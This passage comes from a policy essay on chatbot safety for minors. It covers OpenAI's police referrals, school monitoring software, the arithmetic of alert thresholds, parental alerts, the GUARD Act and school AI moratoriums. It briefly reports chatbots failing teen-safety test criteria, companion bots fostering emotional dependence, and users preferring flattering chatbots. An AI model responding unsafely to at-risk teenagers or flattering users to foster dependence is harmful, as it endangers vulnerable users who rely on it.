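OpenAI's position on calling the police about suicidal teenagers is less clear. In September 2025 it was still working out when to call emergency services if it couldn't reach a parent. Its current page for parents tells them to call emergency services themselves and doesn't mention OpenAI doing so. Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese news feature, describes a policy of reporting threats to others but not self-harm.

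Huxiu's article, based on local reporting and an arrest warrant, describes a case in Florida. A 25-year-old financial analyst, whose girlfriend had left him in March 2026, told ChatGPT that he would kill her by the end of the month. He said he would wait for her with flowers in her gym's car park and shoot her, then himself, if she refused to take him back. OpenAI's software flagged the conversations, its reviewers read them, and the company reported him to the FBI. The FBI passed the records to the county sheriff about six days before his arrest. Detectives compared them with messages he had sent the woman directly.

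An American man who told ChatGPT about a plan to commit murder was arrested after OpenAI reported him. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. His lawyer said he did not own any guns, according to 박 (2026), in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*. The case is strong evidence that a referral can reach the police in time, since he had named a victim, a place and a deadline. Most threats are vaguer, though, and he was an adult.

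In an earlier case, OpenAI decided not to alert the police. In June 2025 it banned the account of a user in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, for violating its rules on violence. Staff debated contacting the Canadian police, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026), but the company decided that it had not seen credible and imminent planning. Eight months later, police say, the account holder, by then 18, killed eight people and injured about 25, according to figures in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

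O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. OpenAI had already loosened its criteria, so a user no longer has to mention a target, method and time before the company calls the police. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account to the police under the new criteria. After police named the attacker, the company discovered that she had opened a second account. A ban alone therefore did little, and nobody who knew her was told. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September for failing to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

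Therapists have faced this question since at least 1976, when California's highest court ruled in the Tarasoff case that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Huxiu notes that American law lets technology companies disclose users' data voluntarily in an emergency but doesn't set a standard for when they should. OpenAI's criteria for alerting someone are therefore largely its own choice.

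OpenAI says it made more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026. ChatGPT has over a billion weekly users, so that is roughly one referral for every five million users. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the company gave no breakdown and no figure for any earlier quarter. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many referrals concerned minors, how many were mistaken, or whether the looser criteria increased the number. OpenAI has promised its first safety report on these questions for early 2027.

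In the same October announcement, OpenAI said ChatGPT would be able to end a conversation in which someone fixates on violence and might pause the account after several such chats. Teenagers will also get less practical information about weapons, even when their questions look harmless, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). Ending a chat can stop a user from rehearsing an attack, but it also ends the chatbot's chance to calm them down. OpenAI is still working on notifying parents when it pauses a teenager's account. It should introduce the notices and the pauses together, so that a parent can talk to the teenager after the chatbot stops.

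Minors are being arrested over what they write to AI, though not always because a chatbot company reported them. In August 2026, an FBI tip led Canadian police to a Montreal minor accused of planning a school attack with AI (Rowe, 2026, *FBI lead RCMP to arrest minor allegedly planning school attack using AI*). Police did not say publicly where the FBI got its information. In Florida, police arrested a 13-year-old after his school's monitoring system detected that he had allegedly asked ChatGPT how to kill a friend in class (Gizmodo, *Teen Arrested After Asking ChatGPT How to Kill His Friend, Police Say*).

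### Software that scans school accounts

Thousands of American school districts use monitoring software such as Gaggle or Lightspeed Alert. It scans what students write on school accounts and devices for signs of self-harm or violence, and alerts school staff and sometimes the police. Their experience is the closest guide to what would happen if chatbot companies sent alerts on a large scale.

*Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, draws on records from Lawrence, Kansas, where the monitoring software Gaggle sent the school district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. Officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 caused by homework. One former student said the software flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because it contained the words "mental health". The district later changed the settings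 to reduce false alarms.

Homework could also trigger false alerts, because students ask chatbots about Romeo's suicide, the effects of an overdose and the causes of eating disorders. A modern language model that reads the whole conversation should raise fewer false alerts than software that reacts to a single phrase. OpenAI does not appear to have published a false alert rate for its parental alerts, so it isn't possible to check this.

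How schools and police responded to an alert mattered as much as whether it was accurate. In Polk County, Florida, the school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, and 72 of them, about one in seven, led to a child's involuntary psychiatric examination. Some of those children may have been in danger, but a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center told the Associated Press that many children remember the experience as traumatic.

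A 13-year-old in Tennessee replied with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans when friends teased her by calling her Mexican. Gaggle detected the joke, and police arrested her that morning. Her mother says officers strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest. State law required the school to report any threat of mass violence to the police. Gaggle's chief executive said the school had not used the product as intended and he wished it had treated the joke as a teachable moment. A chatbot company that calls the police has no more control than Gaggle did over what happens next.

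Companies have done this too. In another case Lurye describes, Snapchat's software detected a girl's joke about school shootings in a private post, the company told the FBI, and police arrested her at school within hours. She had used a personal account on a consumer service, as most students do with chatbots.

The evidence that the software helps is much weaker than the evidence that it does harm. Supporters say it has saved lives. Officials in Lawrence said Gaggle had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, and Lightspeed says its alerts help understaffed schools act early. These claims may well be true, but they come from people who bought or sell the software, and they don't compare schools that use it with similar schools that don't. The best-measured results are the false alarms and the hospital examinations, although the companies keep their false alarm rates private.

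### How many alerts would be right?

As with age checks, when few users are at risk, many alerts will be false. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 teenage users, and 2,000 of them are at acute risk. Its detector catches 80% of those at risk and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. The chatbot sends 1,600 true alerts and 4,990 false ones, so about one in four is correct. It also misses 400 teenagers at acute risk.

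The company could add human review. If reviewers confirm 90% of true alerts and dismiss 90% of false ones, 1,440 true and 499 false alerts remain, so about three in four are correct. The company could instead raise the detector's threshold, so that it catches only 60% of those at risk but wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest.

| Method | True alerts | False alerts | Share that are right | Teenagers at risk missed |
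|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 1,600 | 4,990 | 24% | 400 |
| Detector, then human review | 1,440 | 499 | 74% | 560 |
| Higher threshold | 1,200 | 998 | 55% | 800 |
| Higher threshold, then human review | 1,080 | 100 | 92% | 920 |

With these numbers, review works better than a higher threshold because it removes more false alerts and loses fewer true ones. But it also means that strangers read the conversations of 6,590 teenagers, 4,990 of whom were not at risk. If each review took ten minutes and the alerts arrived over one week, the company would need about 27 full-time reviewers for every million teenagers, some of them working at night.

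The 90% figures are guesses and are probably too high. Reviewers making quick decisions from a few messages will sometimes disagree, as the SAFE-Teen clinicians did. Reviewers who know that a missed suicide could lead to a lawsuit may also escalate doubtful cases, which would increase false alerts.

The share of families who link their accounts matters more than any of these rates. If one teenager in five had a linked parent, only 288 of the 1,440 true alerts would reach a parent, and 1,712 of the 2,000 teenagers at risk would have no parent alerted. A better detector would not help most of them, because they have no linked parent. Getting more families to link accounts would help, as long as alerts are rare and accurate enough that families don't unlink them.

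A company should set a low threshold for asking questions and showing a helpline, a higher one for alerting a parent, and the highest for calling the police. A detector set to react to mild signs might catch 95% of the teenagers at risk and wrongly flag 5% of the others. It would show a helpline unnecessarily to 49,900 students, which would annoy some and harm few. The same error rate would be indefensible for messages to parents, and far worse for calls to the police, since a mistaken police visit can end with a child in a cell.

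### Would teenagers stop talking?

The calculation assumes that students write the same things whether or not the chatbot might tell their parents. Research on health care suggests that some wouldn't. Mock and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Fox and colleagues, which found that adolescents often fear their parents will find out what they tell a health professional.

In *Influence of Physician Confidentiality Assurances on Adolescents' Willingness to Disclose Information and Seek Future Health Care*, Ford, Millstein and colleagues (1997) randomly assigned 562 Californian high-school students to listen to recordings of a doctor's appointment. The doctor promised to keep what the patient said private in some recordings and didn't mention privacy in others. The promise raised the share of students willing to talk about sex, drugs or their mental health from 39% to about 47%, and the share willing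 to come back from 53% to 67%.

The researchers also compared two promises. When the doctor promised complete confidentiality, 72% of the students would have returned. When he explained that he would have to tell someone in certain dangerous situations, 62% would have. The second promise is close to what a chatbot with narrow alerts could honestly offer, and it still did better than saying nothing about privacy.

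Teenagers may seek less help when their parents always find out. Reddy, Fleming and Swain surveyed 950 girls under 18 at family planning clinics in Wisconsin for *Effect of Mandatory Parental Notification on Adolescent Girls' Use of Sexual Health Care Services* (2002). If the clinics had to tell parents about prescriptions for contraception, 59% said they would stop using some or all of the services, or delay tests or treatment for sexually transmitted infections. Almost none said they would stop having sex.

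Both studies measured what teenagers said they would do, and talking to a doctor differs from typing to a chatbot. Chatbot users may value secrecy more, since most young people who ask a chatbot for mental health advice tell nobody. They can also avoid alerts by refusing to link accounts, using the website signed out or opening another chatbot, all of which are far easier than changing doctors.

These results favour narrow alerts with clear rules. When a teenager links her account, OpenAI could tell her which situations lead to an alert and what her parent will see. It could repeat this when she first mentions something serious. Some teenagers would then say less, which is a real drawback. But a teenager who learns about the alerts only when her mother confronts her about one may stop confiding in any chatbot or any adult.

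### When the parent is the danger

Alerting a parent can endanger a child who isn't safe at home. If a teenager's father hits her, telling him that she has been discussing self-harm could lead him to question her about what else she said, or to beat her again. A girl who has written about being gay may face the same questions from parents who would throw her out if they knew. The alert contains no transcript, but an angry parent can demand to see her phone.

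Mock and colleagues worked with clinicians to develop grading criteria that require a chatbot to help a teenager find safe support. The criteria treat unsafe or unavailable adults as a limit on what the chatbot can suggest, and they don't make the teenager responsible for confronting the person who hurts her.

OpenAI's page for parents describes no exception to its parental alerts for teenagers in dangerous homes. Its reviewers might hold back an alert if a teenager mentioned violence, but abused children often don't mention it. If a teenager's parents are separated and her account is linked to her mother's, OpenAI will alert her mother even when the teenager is spending the week at her father's.

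A company could let a teenager name a second adult in advance, such as an aunt, as adults can with Trusted Contact. Reviewers would contact that person if the conversation suggested that a parent was the danger. But an adult who is grooming the teenager could persuade her to choose him, and asking a parent to approve the choice would defeat the purpose. Verified professionals, such as a school counsellor or child protection helpline staff, would be safer contacts. If none is available, the company should connect her to a helpline and not alert the parent.

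### Parent or helpline: California's choice

From July 2027, California will let a company respond to an imminent threat of suicide or self-harm either by alerting a linked parent or by giving the child a direct way to reach a crisis line.

Most companies that do only what the law requires will prefer a helpline button. It costs little, works for teenagers who have no linked parent, and can't send a false alarm to a worried family. It also lets a teenager reach a trained person at once, without anyone reading her messages first or alerting a violent parent.

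The teenager has to press the button to reach a counsellor, and if she has decided to die, she may not want to talk. A parent can also take the pills out of the bathroom cabinet and sit with her until morning, which a counsellor can't do. The law is therefore wrong to treat offering a counsellor and alerting a parent as substitutes.

A better rule would require the direct connection in every such case. It would also require an alert to a linked parent once a reviewer has confirmed the threat, unless something suggests that telling the parent would put her in danger. The law already includes that exception. If alerts were required, companies afraid of lawsuits might send them on weak evidence, and teenagers might respond by unlinking their accounts. Keeping the threshold at a credible and imminent threat would limit this. Companies could also publish how many alerts they send and how many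 of those parents later say were mistaken.

California's law requires telling the child about an alert, and the best time to do so depends on the danger. When there are hours to spare, the chatbot should warn the child before sending the alert and offer to help them talk to a parent, as Trusted Contact does for adults. When the danger is immediate, it should tell the child as it sends the alert and keep talking to them until someone arrives.

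## Should minors be kept off general chatbots?

Age checks, default settings for teenagers and parental alerts are measures for companies that let minors use their chatbots. A simpler policy would keep minors off them until they turn 18. Senators, some companies and two large school districts have proposed or adopted versions of this policy.

### The GUARD Act

Senator Josh Hawley introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. The original version would have required every chatbot company to check every user's age and bar minors from any "AI companion". The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22 to 0 at the end of April 2026, according to Medill, Northwestern's journalism school. The replacement text, which appears with the original in the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026), would require accounts and age checks only for companions. On the day the law took effect, companies would have to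 freeze all existing companion accounts until users proved they were adults. Minors could not get back in, even with a parent's permission.

Whether a student could still use ChatGPT for homework depends on what counts as a companion. The amended U.S. Senate text covers a chatbot that simulates a relationship or an emotional interaction with the user and that also shows lasting affection, presents itself as a character or social being, or engages in "interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user". A chatbot that sticks to chemistry falls outside this definition, but it may be covered if the 15-year-old writes that she sees no point in going to school and it responds with sympathy. The original bill's definition depended on what a company had designed its chatbot to do, but the amended one depends on how the chatbot behaves, so OpenAI could not rely on having built a general tool.

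Because penalties can reach $250,000 per violation, a cautious company might exclude minors from the whole service or give them a version that won't respond to feelings. That version would let the student finish her worksheet but would ignore what she wrote at 10:40.

Another part of the bill would fine companies up to $250,000 per offence if they knowingly or recklessly offer a chatbot that induces minors to harm themselves or engages them in sexually explicit conduct. It would apply to general assistants whether or not they count as companions. It would not bar anyone from using them, and Congress could pass it without the ban.

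The bill went onto the Senate's calendar on 11 May and has not become law. Senators have attached a different children's safety bill, which would let more abuse victims sue online platforms, to the annual defence bill, according to *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026). Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse.

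Other chatbot bills in Congress have moved away from excluding minors. Senator Jon Husted's CHAT Act would have barred minors from companion chatbots unless a parent registered the account, but his July 2026 version would let them state their own age and give them protective settings.

### Companies that turn minors away

In November 2025, after several weeks of tightening time limits, the companion service Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters. Teenagers could still use the characters to make stories and videos. A general assistant can't as easily remove open-ended conversation for minors, because students also use it to get help with homework.

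Anthropic doesn't allow minors to use Claude, but a student who gets in by affirming that she is 18 has no teenage settings to protect her. In the SAFE-Teen tests, Claude Opus 5.5 failed more than twice as often without a teen-aware prompt as with one. Any company that excludes minors should therefore also prepare for those who get past the check. Anthropic's helpline banner, which appears regardless of the user's age, partly does this.

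### New York and Los Angeles

On 2 September 2026, New York City announced a one-year moratorium on student use of generative AI through eighth grade, when students are about 14. It affects nearly 600,000 students, two-thirds of the total, according to *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026). Education Week reported that the city would turn off AI features in roughly 38 other classroom tools on school devices and drop any tool whose AI it couldn't turn off. High-school students may still use AI for limited purposes such as career preparation, and disabled students and English learners can keep their assistive technology, according to *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade* (Gould, 2026).

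Los Angeles announced a broader moratorium later that day. It covers all of the district's estimated 378,000 students, but only on district devices, according to Tech Policy Press' *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*. Previously, students 13 and older could use approved tools after completing digital citizenship lessons, K-12 Dive reports.

New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he had "yet to see a study" showing that AI benefits elementary and middle school students, according to Fox Business' *Mamdani bans generative AI for students until 9th grade*. The large American maths trial in that age group mostly supports his claim, because students who used the AI tutor did no better overall on a later test.

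Even on school devices, the bans are hard to make complete. Google puts an AI summary above its search results by default, and Los Angeles could only tell students not to interact with it. Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, points out that students can't easily "unsee" the answer.

### The case for keeping minors out

Supporters of exclusion think companies should have to show that a product is safe before children use it. Chatbot companies released their products first and added teenage settings later. SAFE-Teen gives this argument some support, because every chatbot it tested still failed some criteria with a teen-aware prompt. Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown University professor who studies technology and families, told Klein that "right now, we're just not even close" to safe products for schools, and that she hoped the moratoriums would give people time to work out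 how to build them.

Common Sense Media's fact sheet *Advanced AI Chatbots* similarly argues that children who start with schoolwork and move on to personal topics are more likely to treat a chatbot's answers as advice from a trusted friend. The sheet gives no source for this, and the surveys and logs can't yet show whether homework leads students to confide in chatbots. The sheet doesn't call for a total ban and supports New York's bill, which keeps unsafe features from minors but lets them use the rest.

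Common Sense Media also rejects leaving the problem to families. Its *Protecting Kids in the AI Era* calls technology "more powerful and persuasive than the notion of personal responsibility". Parents know little about their children's chatbot use, which supports this view. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Ban AI chatbots for children* argues for a full ban, partly by comparing chatbots with social media.

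A better argument for a full ban starts from Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026), which attributes the harms of companion bots to missing guardrails, designs that create emotional dependence, and disruption of children's social development. Companies can fix the first two. But even a polite, well-tested chatbot might harm a teenager's social development if she gets used to a friend who is never bored or offended. If that harm were large, only keeping her away would prevent it. The evidence doesn't yet suggest that it is large for general assistants. Friend-like chat was uncommon in the typing that Maheux and colleagues studied, even with companion apps included.

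Kelly Clancy, who leads a New York parents' group, told Klein that bans can also force companies to change their products. That is plausible for firms that sell reading software to schools, because New York is a huge customer, but less so for OpenAI, whose teenage users mostly open their own accounts.

### The case against a ban

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, opposes both bans and universal age checks. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues that lawmakers are copying social media rules that already work badly. A ban would make adults prove their age and would cut teenagers off from support that is available at any hour, while more than 122 million people in the United States live with a shortage of mental health professionals. Ambrose also expects First Amendment challenges.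 Abroad, France's Constitutional Council blocked a social media ban for under-15s in August 2026, according to Techdirt's *protect the children*.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, warned that the original text of the GUARD Act could stop teenagers from using chatbots for homework. The amendment resolves the EFF's complaint about age checks on every chatbot. Its other complaints still apply, because the definition of a companion remains ambiguous and the bill treats a 7-year-old and a 17-year-old alike.

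The EFF has also objected to a law that would let minors use general chatbots. The CHATBOT Act would require a parent's consent for teenagers and make companies offer family accounts with a full record of a teenager's conversations and tools for analysing them. *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026) argues that families differ in how much independence they give a 17-year-old, and that nobody needs a parent's permission to borrow a library book. It also warns that hackers and hostile relatives would want the stored conversations. ITIF is also concerned about these records, especially for children whose parents don't have their interests at heart.

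Mullin's objection applies even more strongly to a ban, which gives parents no choice. But every default imposes some model of parenting. For example, OpenAI's decision not to show parents their children's conversations applies even to families that would choose otherwise.

### What the critics would do instead

ITIF mainly proposes a "child flag", a device setting that parents can switch on so that apps and websites block age-restricted content. It also supports parental controls, crisis protocols and more research. The child flag needs no identity documents, but it helps least where parents are least involved. ITIF opposes mandatory time limits and bans on flattery, partly because users prefer flattering chatbots. That preference is weak evidence of benefit, since students in the English reading trial preferred the chatbot to taking notes but learned less from it.

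The EFF wants regulators to enforce existing laws on privacy and deceptive products, and wants the FTC's inquiry into chatbots to inform Congress. That order is reasonable but slow. If the inquiry takes as long as the FTC's study of social media, a 14-year-old who was using ChatGPT when it began could be an adult before the findings are published.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to require every chatbot to start in a mode where it doesn't present itself as a person. This would address emotional attachment without barring anyone or checking ages, but an impersonal chatbot could still respond badly to a suicidal message.

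### Would students stay out?

Australia's minimum age of 16 for social media is the closest large test of excluding minors. The Australian government said in January 2026 that platforms had removed about 4.7 million accounts. That figure doesn't show how many children stopped using social media, because one child can have several accounts and open new ones. In August, Techdirt's Mike Masnick, a persistent critic of the policy, wrote that most children had found ways around it and that those it did shut out were the most marginalised. Even if he is right about evasion, children may be spending less time on social media, which is the more important measure.

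A chatbot ban would probably be easier to evade than a social media ban, because a student can switch chatbots and lose almost nothing, while a teenager who leaves a social network loses contact with friends who stay. Parents may also help their children get around it. Mullin cites studies showing that most under-13s with social media accounts opened them with a parent's consent.

If some students can get around a ban, its effect depends on how many do and how much worse their new chatbot is. The average SAFE-Teen failure rates, 24.9% with the teen-aware prompt and 43.3% without it, allow a rough estimate. Suppose a ban closes the protected version, and some students have the same conversations with an unprotected chatbot while the others stop. If 40% carry on, the failure rate averaged over all the original students falls from 24.9% to 17.3%. If 70% carry on, it rises to 30.3%. The ban reduces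 failures only if fewer than 58% carry on.

| Chatbot before the ban | Chatbot used by those who carry on | The ban reduces failures if fewer than this share carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Average, teen-aware prompt (24.9%) | Average, no added prompt (43.3%) | 58% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, teen-aware prompt (9.9%) | GPT-6.1 Sol, no added prompt (14.0%) | 71% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, teen-aware prompt (9.9%) | Gemini 4 Argon, no added prompt (61.4%) | 16% |

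The second row describes a student who stays on the same service with a false birth date, and the third describes one who moves to a chatbot that did much worse in the tests. The real thresholds are probably lower, because the students most attached to chatbots are the most likely to keep using them. Nobody appears to have published a count of where Character.AI's teenage users went, which would be the most useful evidence. As protected versions improve, a ban has to be harder to evade to do any good.

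These figures cover only harm. They support keeping minors out of companion services and romantic roleplay, where a protected version offers teenagers little they need, but not keeping 13- to 17-year-olds out of general assistants, because those who stopped using them would also lose the homework help.

### Students with nobody else to ask

The harm from a ban would fall mostly on students from poorer families, who do more of their schoolwork with chatbots. A richer student without ChatGPT may still have a tutor or a parent who can help with homework.

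Minors would lose less from a ban than the amount they use chatbots suggests. If a student has been copying answers, a ban may lower her homework marks but leave her learning unchanged or even better, as the Turkish experiment suggests. Students who use a chatbot to have a method explained again or a text put into simpler English would lose the most. New York exempted assistive technology for disabled students and English learners, but the GUARD Act does not. The act does exempt tools with a narrow purpose, so a chatbot limited to mathematics would probably remain legal, but a student would need a separate tool for each subject.

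### Homework after a school ban

Minors can still use personal chatbot accounts under a school ban. New York's policy gives no clear guidance on using AI outside school, according to Brooklyn Magazine, and News From The States reports that the Los Angeles ban applies to school-issued devices. More minors use AI on their own devices than on school devices, so most could keep using it. In Los Angeles, teenagers also lose the approved tools that came with lessons on how to use them.

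A ban can still change homework if teachers change what they set. If no student may use AI in school, a teacher can have students write essays in class and assign homework as practice that doesn't count towards a grade, so they have less reason to copy answers at home. She could do the same without a ban, but a district rule spares her from arguing about it with each parent.

New York's cut-off is easier to defend than the Los Angeles policy because most of the students it covers are under 13, the usual minimum age for a personal account. The schools are mostly following the companies' own rules. A 17-year-old in Los Angeles can legally use ChatGPT after school, and will probably have to use a similar tool at university or work within a year or two.

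The Los Angeles school board's AI committee has meetings scheduled until April 2027, according to LAist. The district can track app use to the second on its own devices, but not on students' phones at home. It would have to ask students what they use there and compare their answers with those from a similar district that kept its chatbots. California usually publishes its state test results in the autumn, months after the committee's last scheduled meeting.
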